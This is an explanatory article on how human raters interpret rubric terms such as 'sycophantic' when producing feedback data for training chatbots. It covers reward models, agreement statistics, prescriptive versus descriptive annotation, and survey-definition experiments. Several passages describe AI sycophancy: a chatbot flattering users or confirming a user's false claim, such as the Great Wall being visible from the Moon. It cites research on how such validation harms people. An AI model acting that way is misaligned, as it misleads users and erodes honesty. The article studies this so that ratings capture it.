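# How human raters interpret rubric terms when producing feedback data for AI training

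## Raters, rubrics and agreement scores

Companies that build chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers, and they train later versions on those judgements. These people are called raters (many papers say "annotators" or "labellers"), and their scores, rankings and yes/no verdicts make up feedback data. Raters normally work from a rubric, a written set of criteria with a scale. A judgement can depend largely on a single word in the rubric, or rubric term, such as "helpful", "harmful" or "sycophantic". The rubric's author often gives such a term a stipulated definition, a meaning fixed for the task. This may differ from the term's everyday meaning, which a rater would use without the rubric. If raters apply the everyday meaning, the feedback data record a different judgement from the one the author wanted.

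### From a rating to a trained model

A model generates several answers to a prompt, the text that a user types. The answers differ because generation involves chance. A rater reads them with the rubric at hand and either scores each one against the criteria or picks the better of two. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes rubric scores and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for training models on tasks where nobody can check the answer mechanically.

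Training needs scores for far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. It takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number; to compare two answers, as *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) explains, one scores each separately and sees which number is higher. The usual method of fitting it, according to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), follows the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choice. If answers A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

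$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, it predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, the figure is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices in the feedback data. The developer then has the main model generate new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The calculation usually includes the raters' choices but not the text of the rubric, so the reward model learns whatever the raters took "sycophantic" to mean.

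Direct preference optimization drops the separate reward model and trains the main model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Other developers use an automated grader, a language model that applies a rubric in place of a human rater. *Many Voices, One Reward* summarizes one such method, Rubrics as Rewards, in which a language model writes a rubric for each question from the question and a reference answer, and the resulting scores serve as the reward. With such a grader, the wording of the rubric enters the training directly, and human judgements remain useful for checking whether the grader applies the rubric as people would.

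The form of the rating can matter a good deal. Yang and colleagues had practising lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks, collecting 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences. They had prompted a language model to write each answer at one of three quality levels, which gave them an intended ranking to check the judgements against. The rankings from the pairwise comparisons had a mean correlation of 0.908 with the intended ranking, against 0.150 for the rubric scores, and the comparisons took less than half the time. The gap was much smaller for individual judgements, with 0.669 of the comparisons matching the intended order against 0.542 for the rubric scores, and the intended order was the researchers' own construction. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that explicit criteria produce more exact ratings than a plain choice between two answers.

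### A rating task in 2026

In September 2026, the technology outlet 404 Media reported, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' conversations with ChatGPT and to rate and critique its replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). The contractors' work included making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from anthropomorphizing itself, that is, from writing as though it were a person.

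Other outlets relayed the procedure, in which a contractor reads a user's prompt, writes a short summary of what the user seems to want, and judges four answers. The contractor marks at least three passages in each answer, explains what works or fails in them, and then scores the answer from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hard to improve). *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) reports that the internal guide gives excessive emojis as an example of a typical fault. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, describes the same four answers and scale, and adds that raters pay closer attention to medical, legal or financial answers that lack sources.

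Raters need an explanation of the rule against posing as human before they can apply it. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". All three use "I", so a rater who knew only the dictionary sense of "anthropomorphize" might object to all of them or none.

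One reviewer also complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. This is only one person's account, but changing guidelines are a problem for any long project, because two raters may both follow the instructions faithfully and still disagree if one of them learned a term from an earlier version.

"Sycophantic" seems especially easy to misread in such a task. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* lists it beside fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained, professional language, so it looks like another word about tone. Tom's Hardware reports that the project does not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. A rater who works that way will notice a compliment at once, but could easily miss an answer that goes along with a user's subtle error.

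Some disagreement between raters arises because they aren't trying to apply the rubric, and better definitions would not fix this. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI projects that can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom check the work of others. One person who had rated answers for various AI companies told Cox they had chosen at random or deliberately picked the worst answer.

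### The "sycophantic" example

In a made-up example that later sections also use, a rubric defines an answer as "sycophantic" if it endorses a claim because the user holds it, whatever the tone. In everyday speech, the word means flattering.

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks the chatbot to confirm it. When asked neutrally, the chatbot correctly says that nobody can see the wall from there. One candidate answer calls the user's question brilliant and praises their eye for history, then explains that the claim is wrong. Another confirms the claim in one flat sentence. Under the rubric, only the second answer is sycophantic, but a rater who goes by the word's everyday meaning labels only the first one sycophantic.

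| Candidate answer | Stipulated definition | Everyday meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, corrects the user | Not sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| Cold, accepts the error | Sycophantic | Not sycophantic |
| Warm, accepts the error | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| Cold, corrects the user | Not sycophantic | Not sycophantic |

The first two rows are divergence items, which are test items on which a term's stipulated and everyday meanings give different answers. Reversion means applying the everyday meaning even though the rubric has stipulated another. The last two rows cannot reveal reversion, because a rater who reverts still gets them right. How far raters revert is a question for later evidence.

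Both meanings in the example correspond to real definitions. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) collected definitions of "sycophancy" and its variants from five online dictionaries, and all of them center on flattery or praise. The popular definition in AI research, which they trace to Sharma and colleagues, is the tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. A rater who has never read that research has little reason to infer this second meaning from the word.

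One reason to leave tone out of the term's definition comes from a study in *Science* with 2,405 participants, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, a single exchange with an AI that validated people's conduct made them less willing to apologize or repair a relationship, and giving the AI a neutral, machine-like tone did not remove the effect. The support is indirect, because the study concerned approval of people's actions and the invented rubric concerns claims. Still, the study suggests that a rubric aimed only at gushing language would leave some of the harm in place.

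Researchers can separate how an AI speaks to users from whether it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), the experimenters gave every version of their AI the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and varied only how it responded to participants' views. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as echoing a user's false claim and sycophantic praise as exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the claim is correct.

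Not everyone would accept this stipulation. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats explicit praise as a form of sycophancy in its own right, central to both expert and intuitive understandings of the term. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes that competing definitions have proliferated. It describes broad agreement that a model should not defer to users in the substance of its judgement, but says the status of merely social sycophancy depends on context.

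Ordinary readers seem able to tell agreement from flattery when asked about each separately. Rehani and colleagues had participants read conversations with a chatbot and rate statements about it, such as whether it supported the user's viewpoint or showed excessive flattery. The ratings fell into three related groups, which the researchers named Uncritical Agreement, Obsequiousness and Excitement. In their second study, correlations between the groups ranged from 0.27 to 0.62. So the trouble with the invented rubric probably comes more from using one word for several perceptions than from limits in what raters can perceive.

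The word "because" in the stipulated definition creates a separate difficulty for raters, who normally see only one conversation and have to infer from it why the answer agrees with the user. Researchers can test this by varying what the user says and checking whether the model's judgement changes.

### Measuring agreement

Rubric authors cannot observe directly what a rater takes a word to mean. What they can do cheaply is give the same answers to several raters and see whether the verdicts match. Raw agreement, the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict, is misleading by itself, because raters who hand out verdicts at random will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

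$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict.

Take two raters who each judge the same 100 answers as sycophantic or not. Both say yes to 20 and both say no to 60. On another 10 only the first says yes, and on the remaining 10 only the second does. Raw agreement is $(20 + 60)/100 = 0.80$. Each rater has said yes to 30 answers and no to 70, so by chance they would both say yes with probability $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ and both say no with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and

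$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = \frac{0.22}{0.42} \approx 0.52$$

The raters agreed 80% of the time, compared with the 58% expected by chance. That is 22 of the 42 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a kappa of about 0.52. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level, 1 when it is perfect, and negative when raters agree less often than chance would predict.

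Basic kappa handles two raters and treats all disagreements as equal. Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it works with any number of raters, even if some skipped answers. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a scale like Project Lily's, a 6 against a 7 counts for much less than a 1 against a 7.

A small pilot in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) shows how much correcting for chance can change an agreement score. Three raters, two of whom co-wrote the paper, independently applied a written sycophancy rubric to 48 conversations. On the criterion "user cue", raw pairwise agreement was 80.6%, but alpha was only 0.46. On "alignment shift", raw agreement was slightly higher, at 83.3%, but alpha was 0.64. If all mismatches counted equally, these figures imply chance agreement of about 0.64 on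 the first criterion and 0.54 on the second, so high raw agreement was easier to reach on the first. For the final verdict (sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate), raw agreement was 86.1% and alpha was 0.67. Raters who had not helped develop the framework might well have agreed less.

Whether 0.67 is good enough depends on which convention one follows. On the scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Krippendorff's advice for alpha is stricter. He recommends relying on data at 0.80 or above and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. Landis and Koch called their own divisions arbitrary, and there is no mathematical reason to treat 0.80 as the point at which feedback data become fit to train on.

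Reliability is how consistently raters judge, both compared with one another and with themselves on another day. Validity is how well those judgements measure what the rubric's author meant to measure. Two raters who both take "sycophantic" to mean flattering will agree on all four answers about the Great Wall, with a kappa of 1, and will mislabel two of them. More generally, Yang and colleagues note that raters can agree closely because they have converged on surface cues that are only loosely connected to the quality they are rating.

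## Deciding whether a term carries a set meaning or the rater's own

Suppose a rater labels the warm correction about the Great Wall "sycophantic". The label is an error if the developer wants raters to apply the stipulated definition, but it is useful data if the developer wants to learn which answers ordinary people find sycophantic. The developer therefore has to decide whether the term carries a set meaning or the rater's own before anyone drafts a definition. The decision also affects whom to hire, what to tell them, and whether disagreement between raters counts as a fault.

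### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Later papers call the two options prescriptive and descriptive annotation, terms taken from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues' 2021 paper, *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (NLP is natural language processing, the computer analysis of text). In prescriptive annotation, the people building a dataset write one belief into the guidelines and ask raters to apply it even if they disagree. In descriptive annotation, they ask raters for their own views, as in a survey. A social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive ones.

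Röttger and colleagues don't rank the two approaches, but they criticize datasets whose builders never chose between them, because such datasets neither capture a range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently. Of 11 hate speech and abuse datasets they reviewed, two fitted neither approach clearly and four fitted one only moderately.

They also ran an experiment in which 60 raters, split at random into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Each group worked from different instructions. Agreement is reported here as Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters.

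| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion and ignore what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines, and a request to set personal feelings aside | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One sentence: hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it | 72.5% | 0.15 |

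Raters in the descriptive group agreed 73.9% of the time, only about 7 points above the roughly 67% that the kappa implies would occur by chance. Detailed guidelines made a very large difference.

Raters who read the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters who reported their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little instruction tend to apply their own views, which would be reversion. The inference is plausible, though they drew it from patterns of agreement and not from divergence items. The wording of the definition may also partly explain the result, since "abusive" is about as open to opinion as "hateful".

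In the printed prompts, only the prescriptive group was asked to disregard personal feelings, so the guidelines may not fully explain its higher agreement. The researchers had also picked posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher in every group. Although the 0.78 shows that the guidelines made raters judge alike, it can't show that raters read them as their authors intended, because the researchers report no comparison with reference labels.

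### Extension, evidence and authority

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) applied the distinction to AI feedback data. They separate it from the choice between asking about named qualities, such as harmlessness, and asking only which answer is better. A developer can name a quality without defining it, or ask a broad question and define a good answer in detail, as researchers did when they asked raters which summary was best and described at length what a good summary is. To choose between set and open meanings, Kirk and colleagues suggest asking whether the data should encode one specific belief or capture a diversity of beliefs.

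That question doesn't address why a developer might want raters' own views. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and each has different consequences for defining a term.

A rater's role may be only to apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. The rater should then answer as the developer would, so the term needs a stipulated definition. Reference labels make sense here, and the developer can overrule any rating it thinks is wrong. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing raters.

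In the role Coyne calls evidence, raters tell the developer something it doesn't already know. The right definition of a term then depends on what the evidence is about. When raters judge whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a medicine, the developer can explain what "correct" covers but can't stipulate the answer, and it should hire people who know about doses. When they judge whether repeating an offensive song lyric is offensive, the developer wants to learn what a community thinks, so it needs the everyday meaning of the word, and a narrow stipulated definition would get in the way. Agreement between raters is a reasonable check on the dose. For offensiveness, Coyne advises against using either agreement scores or the developer's own reference labels, and would keep the percentage of raters who said yes.

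Raters may also have authority, meaning that they decide the matter and the developer has reason to comply even if it thinks they are mistaken. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature, chosen at random to represent the public, and would have them decide questions such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. When raters have this role, a definition can only set the outer limits of a term, because Coyne requires only that a rater's view of a term like "harmful" be a reasonable view of harmfulness. This is the most demanding of the three roles. The developer has to consent to it, and Coyne concedes that such consent is rarely explicit.

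Coyne's account also shows that "descriptive" can cover two different questions. Röttger and colleagues told raters to ignore what other people might think, while one of Coyne's sample prompts asks whether *most people* would find an answer offensive. A rater who isn't offended by a joke, but knows that most people would be, would answer no if asked about their own reaction and yes if asked about most people's.

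Some roles can be combined. A developer might stipulate that "offensive" means whatever its users would find offensive, which fixes a definition but leaves its content to other people's everyday judgement. Coyne accepts this arrangement, provided that the developer picks raters for their ability to judge what those users would find offensive and not for their agreement with its staff. Extension and authority cannot be combined, because raters' authority rests on their independence, which the developer removes by selecting them for agreement and correcting them when they disagree.

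### Asking about features or about the rule

Even with a fixed definition, a developer can either ask raters whether an answer has the features listed in the definition and then decide from their replies whether it breaks the rule, or ask them directly whether it breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two methods give different results, though logically they should match.

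The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and a set of guidelines for forum comments. Each code listed three forbidden features. Under the pet code, for example, a dog was unsuitable if it was large, was badly groomed or looked aggressive. Some raters were shown the list of features but not the rule, and marked which features each item had. The researchers counted a violation if a rater marked at least one. Other raters read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. Each code had 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people rated every item under each set of instructions.

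The feature questions produced more violations under all four codes. The gap averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups of raters differed significantly on 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals, and on 63% of the meals that had already divided raters.

Raters who had not seen the rule said yes more often on 11 of the 12 features taken one at a time. Answering three questions gives them three chances to say yes, which could inflate their count of violations, but it cannot fully explain the gap. Telling these raters the purpose of the judgement, for instance whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school, did not close the gap either. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who judge violations give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could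 harm someone.

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against the rule verdicts. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate than those trained on rule labels, and more often flagged violations where human judges of the rule had found none. On average, accuracy fell by as much as it did when 20–40% of the training labels were corrupted or 50–95% of the data was discarded. In the forum-comment setting, using a larger model with feature labels raised accuracy by about 2%, while switching the smaller model to rule labels raised it by about 5.5%. Results in that setting varied a good deal between training runs.

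Balagopalan and colleagues measure accuracy by agreement with the rule verdicts because they want automated systems to reproduce human judgements of violation. A developer whose raters apply its own definition could reasonably treat the feature labels as correct instead. If one forbidden feature is enough for a violation, a rater who sees a large dog and lets it through is wrong. The study doesn't establish whether asking about features or violations is better in general, but it gives rubric authors good reason not to switch questions partway through a project, and not to train on feature labels when the product will judge violations.

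For the Great Wall rubric, asking whether an answer endorses a claim because the user holds it would probably draw more yeses than asking whether the answer breaks a rule against sycophancy. Nobody in this study rated chatbot answers, so this is a guess from dogs and school lunches. (Balagopalan and colleagues call their feature questions "descriptive", which is not the sense that Röttger and colleagues gave the word. Raters who answer feature questions may be applying somebody else's code.)

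### The case for leaving a term open

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, largely left "helpful," "honest" and "harmful" undefined for the raters who produced the feedback data behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Raters chose the more helpful and honest of two answers or, for a separate dataset, the more harmful one, mostly by their own sense of the words. The researchers reasoned that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalize. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

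The raters' choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers' stated aim, quoted by Kirk and colleagues, was "not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean", so the low agreement doesn't show that the raters missed a set target. The data were still usable, since a reward model trained on them picked the intended answer in 86% of comparisons on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another group had reported an average human score of 75% on that test.

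The crowd was small, however, and at one stage about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data. Raters weren't entirely free to interpret the terms either. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful", which partly defined "helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts, and raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a set of questions for documenting how a dataset came about, describes a more deliberate version in a hypothetical project to rate 20,000 tweets for "toxicity". The team gives raters an existing definition (rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion) and intentionally leaves it somewhat open. It tells raters that it expects varied interpretations and wants their personal best judgement, and it recruits people with direct experience of online harassment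 because it values their reading of the word. But it also picks several tweets it considers unambiguously toxic and drops any rater who disagrees.

That screening is in some tension with inviting raters to differ. It is defensible if the chosen tweets fall outside any reasonable reading of "toxic", since even an open term can have limits. But each less obvious tweet added to the screen would bring the project closer to applying the team's own definition. The case is invented, so it is not evidence of how real raters would respond.

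A term left open to raters' judgment can still have a definition. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives a worked example that uses prescriptive guidelines for content moderation and a looser definition, with fewer criteria, for collecting opinions. Raters may not give their own view even when a term is undefined. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which workers saw the people who set the task as better informed and tried to judge as those people would. A developer that wants personal opinions should therefore ask for them explicitly, as Röttger and colleagues did.

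Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a more recent argument for openness in *From Noise to Nuance*, which compares the methods of 101 papers on subjective labelling with those of qualitative research. They argue that raters' differing interpretations are information that most projects throw away, and recommend asking raters to explain their labels and letting them add new ones. They accept that people content with simpler labels may not need these steps.

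Surveying opinion properly is also expensive, because Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of beliefs about each item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds. One study they cite had 641 raters but only 15 texts. Without a fixed meaning, it is also hard to tell a sincere minority view from a mistake or from an answer by someone with no settled opinion.

### The case for fixing it

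Written guidelines let outsiders see which belief a dataset encodes and object to it. They also keep responsibility with the developer. If raters only extend the developer's own judgement, it can't say that it had good reason not to interfere with their judgements, as it could under Coyne's evidence and authority roles.

The more practical benefit of a set meaning is consistency. A developer usually wants a model to behave in one way. Detailed guidelines raised agreement between raters from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78 on posts chosen to be contentious. A set meaning also makes it possible to call a rating wrong. When two raters disagree, either one has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the developer can find out which. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having raters record the guideline behind each label, which most projects don't do. In the Great Wall example,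 a reviewer could then see whether a rater had applied the criterion about endorsing claims or was objecting to the compliments.

Fixing a term's meaning also has drawbacks. No guidelines cover every case, so raters still have to use their own judgement in some, and whoever chooses which belief to encode may overlook people who had no part in the choice. Leaving the term open does not necessarily solve that problem. Kirk and colleagues point out that a small, unrepresentative group often still determines the meaning, and that its influence can be harder to see because nobody wrote the meaning down. A set meaning seems better for most terms in a training rubric, since the ratings will shape a single model's behaviour and few projects can afford enough raters per answer to survey opinion. The main exceptions are terms meant to capture how an answer strikes people.

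### Assigning each term

Coyne recommends choosing a role for each quality separately, rather than one role for the whole rubric. An author can do this by applying the same steps to each term.

1. Split the term if it bundles several judgements. Coyne notes that "helpful" can break down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and these may call for different treatment.
2. Ask what would make a rating wrong. It could be the developer's policy, a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks, or the views of some community. If reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing settles the matter, the developer has to choose between its own policy and a representative panel. Coyne would mostly leave style to the developer, whose product it is, and politically contested questions to the public.
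3. Test that answer on a disputed item. An author who would simply correct a careful rater's verdict wants a set meaning. One who would wonder whether the rater knew better is looking for evidence, and one who would act on the verdict while still disagreeing has given raters authority.
4. Tell raters, term by term, whether to apply a definition, report what other people think or give their own view. With a set meaning, also decide whether they should report features or judge violations.
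5. Choose the checks before collecting any data, and record the choice where later users of the data will find it.

Four terms from the examples above would come out as follows.

| Term | What settles a dispute | Who should rate | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sycophantic", as stipulated | The developer's definition | People who apply the definition reliably | Reference labels and agreement |
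| "Correct", of a medicine dose | Medical fact | People with medical knowledge | Agreement and outside sources |
| "Offensive" | What the community thinks | A representative sample | Who is in the sample; keep the percentage of yeses |
| "Appropriate to answer", of a contested political question | The panel's decision | A random, representative panel | How the panel was drawn; fix the voting rule beforehand |

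By the same test, Project Lily's rule against anthropomorphizing seems to carry a set meaning. Company policy determines which uses of "I" OpenAI permits, so a rater's own opinion of them is irrelevant.

When a rubric mixes the two kinds of term without making clear which is which, raters have to guess. Coyne's example is a 2022 OpenAI instruction to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which gave raters no way to know whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own convictions. The resulting data mix answers to different questions. Coyne suggests this may partly explain the low agreement common in the field, but has not tested the idea. The people running a project can be just as unclear. Kirk and colleagues found one paper that describes judging summaries as subjective and, on the same page, refers to "noise" in the labels, though it also states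 that averaging more labels would not resolve every difficulty.

Suppose ten raters judge the warm correction about the Great Wall, and four of them call it sycophantic. If the rubric didn't specify whether "sycophantic" had a set meaning or the rater's own, nobody can tell whether four raters made an error or 40% of people dislike the compliments. A majority vote wouldn't solve this. If the term had a set meaning and each rater had an independent 40% chance of reverting to their own, a majority vote of three raters would mislabel about 35% of such answers. If the developer wanted the raters' opinions, the vote would discard the minority views the developer was trying to collect.

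Mixing the two approaches without saying so can also mislead the public. Coyne warns of companies that say their raters judge independently but drop those who disagree with company staff. When the model later causes harm, the raters appear partly to blame, even though the company controlled the ratings.

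## Finding the terms that raters will read in their everyday sense

When a developer decides that a term has a set meaning, someone writes a definition for the raters, but the raters may not use it. Experiments with tweet raters, survey respondents and mock jurors suggest that people do use definitions, but unreliably. A definition seems to help most when someone explains the part that applies to the case at hand, and much less when people are only given it to read. Telling people to ignore what they already think a word means seems to achieve very little.

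A rater who gives a wrong rating hasn't always reverted to the everyday sense of a term. In *Everyday Concepts and Classification Errors*, Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues distinguish two ways people misinterpret survey questions. Respondents may not realize that the survey uses an everyday word in a technical sense, or they may have trouble deciding whether a borderline case fits the sense they have in mind. A rater who passes the flat answer about the Great Wall because it contains no flattery is using the wrong sense of "sycophantic". But a rater who can't decide about an answer calling the wall "arguably" visible may have the right sense and be unsure how to apply it.

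To catch raters reverting to a term's everyday sense, a researcher needs items that would be rated differently under that sense than under the rubric's definition. The researcher also needs to compare people who have the definition with people who don't, to see whether the definition changed anything.

### Twitter's definition of hateful conduct

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) compared raters who saw a definition with raters who didn't, but it did not include items chosen because the defined and everyday senses of the term would give different answers. In an online survey, 56 people judged 20 tweets from a collection of German tweets about the European refugee crisis. They answered whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers randomly assigned 25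 of them to see Twitter's definition of "hateful conduct" at the start and above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition and went by their own opinion.

| | With the definition | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% | .26 |
| Tweets participants would ban | 32.6% | 17.6% | .01 |
| Mean offensiveness (1–6) | 3.49 | 3.42 | .55 |

The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the definition had no effect. People with the definition called somewhat fewer tweets hate speech, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The two groups differed clearly on banning. People without the definition would have banned fewer than half as many tweets as they called hate speech, while those with it answered the two questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases.

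Ross and colleagues conclude that participants partly aligned their own opinion with the definition. A more modest reading is that participants who saw Twitter's definition may have taken both questions to ask whether the tweet broke a rule, because the definition was itself a rule about what users may not post ("You may not promote violence against..."). Their feelings about the tweets don't seem to have changed much, since the offensiveness ratings were almost the same.

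Agreement was poor for every question and group, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.18 and 0.29, and the definition did not consistently improve it. Six of the researchers, who all knew the published definitions, had reached an alpha of only 0.38 when they rated the wider collection of 541 tweets, with two people rating each tweet. Röttger and colleagues' raters also agreed with each other no more when they had a one-sentence definition than when they gave their own opinions.

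The result most relevant to reversion is the correlation between the two groups' judgments. For each tweet, Ross and colleagues took the percentage of people in each group who called it hate speech. The two sets of percentages correlated at 0.895, and the researchers infer that both groups were measuring the same underlying thing. The correlation can't establish that people read the definition and then judged the tweets as they would have without it. It reflects how similarly the two groups ranked the tweets and is unaffected by any general shift in the percentages. If the definition had lowered every tweet's percentage by exactly 8 points, the correlation would have been 1.

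A high correlation would also appear if everyone had followed the definition, provided that it led to the same answer as the everyday meaning on most of the 20 tweets. Twitter's definition covers attacks on people because of traits such as race or religion. Many readers might find a furious insult to a single politician hateful even if it fell outside that definition, and including tweets like that could have helped show which meaning people were using. The researchers also had no reference labels, so they couldn't count how many answers were right under the definition. With 25 people in one group and 31 in the other, the experiment could have missed a real effect on how people applied the words "hate speech". It is good evidence that showing people a definition doesn't guarantee agreement, but only weak evidence about which meaning they were using.

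### Official definitions of household words

Government surveys have the same difficulty as rubrics. A survey that counts bathrooms or jobs needs everyone to count them the same way, so the agency running it writes an official definition of each word. In *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, the psychologists Conrad and Schober describe their experiment, published in full in 1997, on whether people answer by those definitions.

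They gave respondents fictional floor plans, receipts and short stories, then asked them 12 questions from three US government surveys on employment, housing and purchases. Because the scenarios were invented, the official definitions fixed a correct answer to every question. Half the scenarios were straightforward. For a question about half bathrooms, the straightforward floor plan might show a room with a toilet and a sink, which anyone would count. The complicated version had a room with only one fixture. The official definition requires two, so that room doesn't count, but respondents couldn't know this from the question.

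Half of the 22 professional interviewers read each question exactly as written and never explained a word. The other half could say whatever they liked to make sure respondents understood the question as its designers intended. In straightforward cases, respondents answered correctly about 97% of the time with the strict interviewers and 98% with the flexible ones. In complicated cases, the figures were 28% and 87%.

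Nobody had given those respondents the official definition, so the 28% can't be the result of reverting from it to everyday meaning. Using the same everyday sense of the words throughout, they were almost perfect on half the cases and wrong on nearly three-quarters of the rest. A rubric author who tested a definition only on straightforward answers would see 97% and conclude that raters had understood it.

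Only the figure for the flexible interviews bears on reversion. In those interviews, ordinary people who heard an unfamiliar definition of a familiar word mostly applied it. Conrad and Schober found that when a flexible interviewer gave explicit information, both the information and the answer were accurate in 87% of cases, while in 6% the information was accurate but the answer was wrong. So people answered wrongly about one time in 15 after hearing accurate information, and some of those errors probably had causes other than reversion.

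These conditions were favourable because the definitions were fairly clear, terms like "half bathroom" were uncontroversial, and a trained interviewer could talk the case through by phone. This help also raised the median interview time from 3.4 minutes to 11.5.

In *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker looked for less time-consuming versions of flexible interviewing. They ran the same procedure with 66 new respondents and varied whether interviewers explained a term only on request or also when they thought it necessary, and whether they used the official wording or their own. All these versions produced more correct answers than strict interviewing and fewer than fully flexible interviewing. Interviews took between 7 and 8 minutes. Across all the versions, each extra minute was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 7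 percentage points in complicated cases.

Whether interviewers waited for a request mattered more than how they phrased the explanation. Respondents often didn't know they needed help. In the earlier experiment, flexible interviewers explained something in 90% of complicated cases, but respondents had asked for an explanation in only 39%. A rater who misreads "sycophantic" is in the same position, because the word is familiar and nothing prompts them to ask about it. If raters have a help channel for questions about the rubric, they will therefore probably ask about terms that look difficult, but often won't ask about easy-looking terms they have misread.

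An explanation also had to be relevant. In 26 of the 272 cases where interviewers gave some clarification, they read or paraphrased only parts of the definition that didn't apply to the scenario. Respondents then got about 40% of answers right, not much better than the 27% with no explanation. Long definitions carry this risk even when they are entirely correct.

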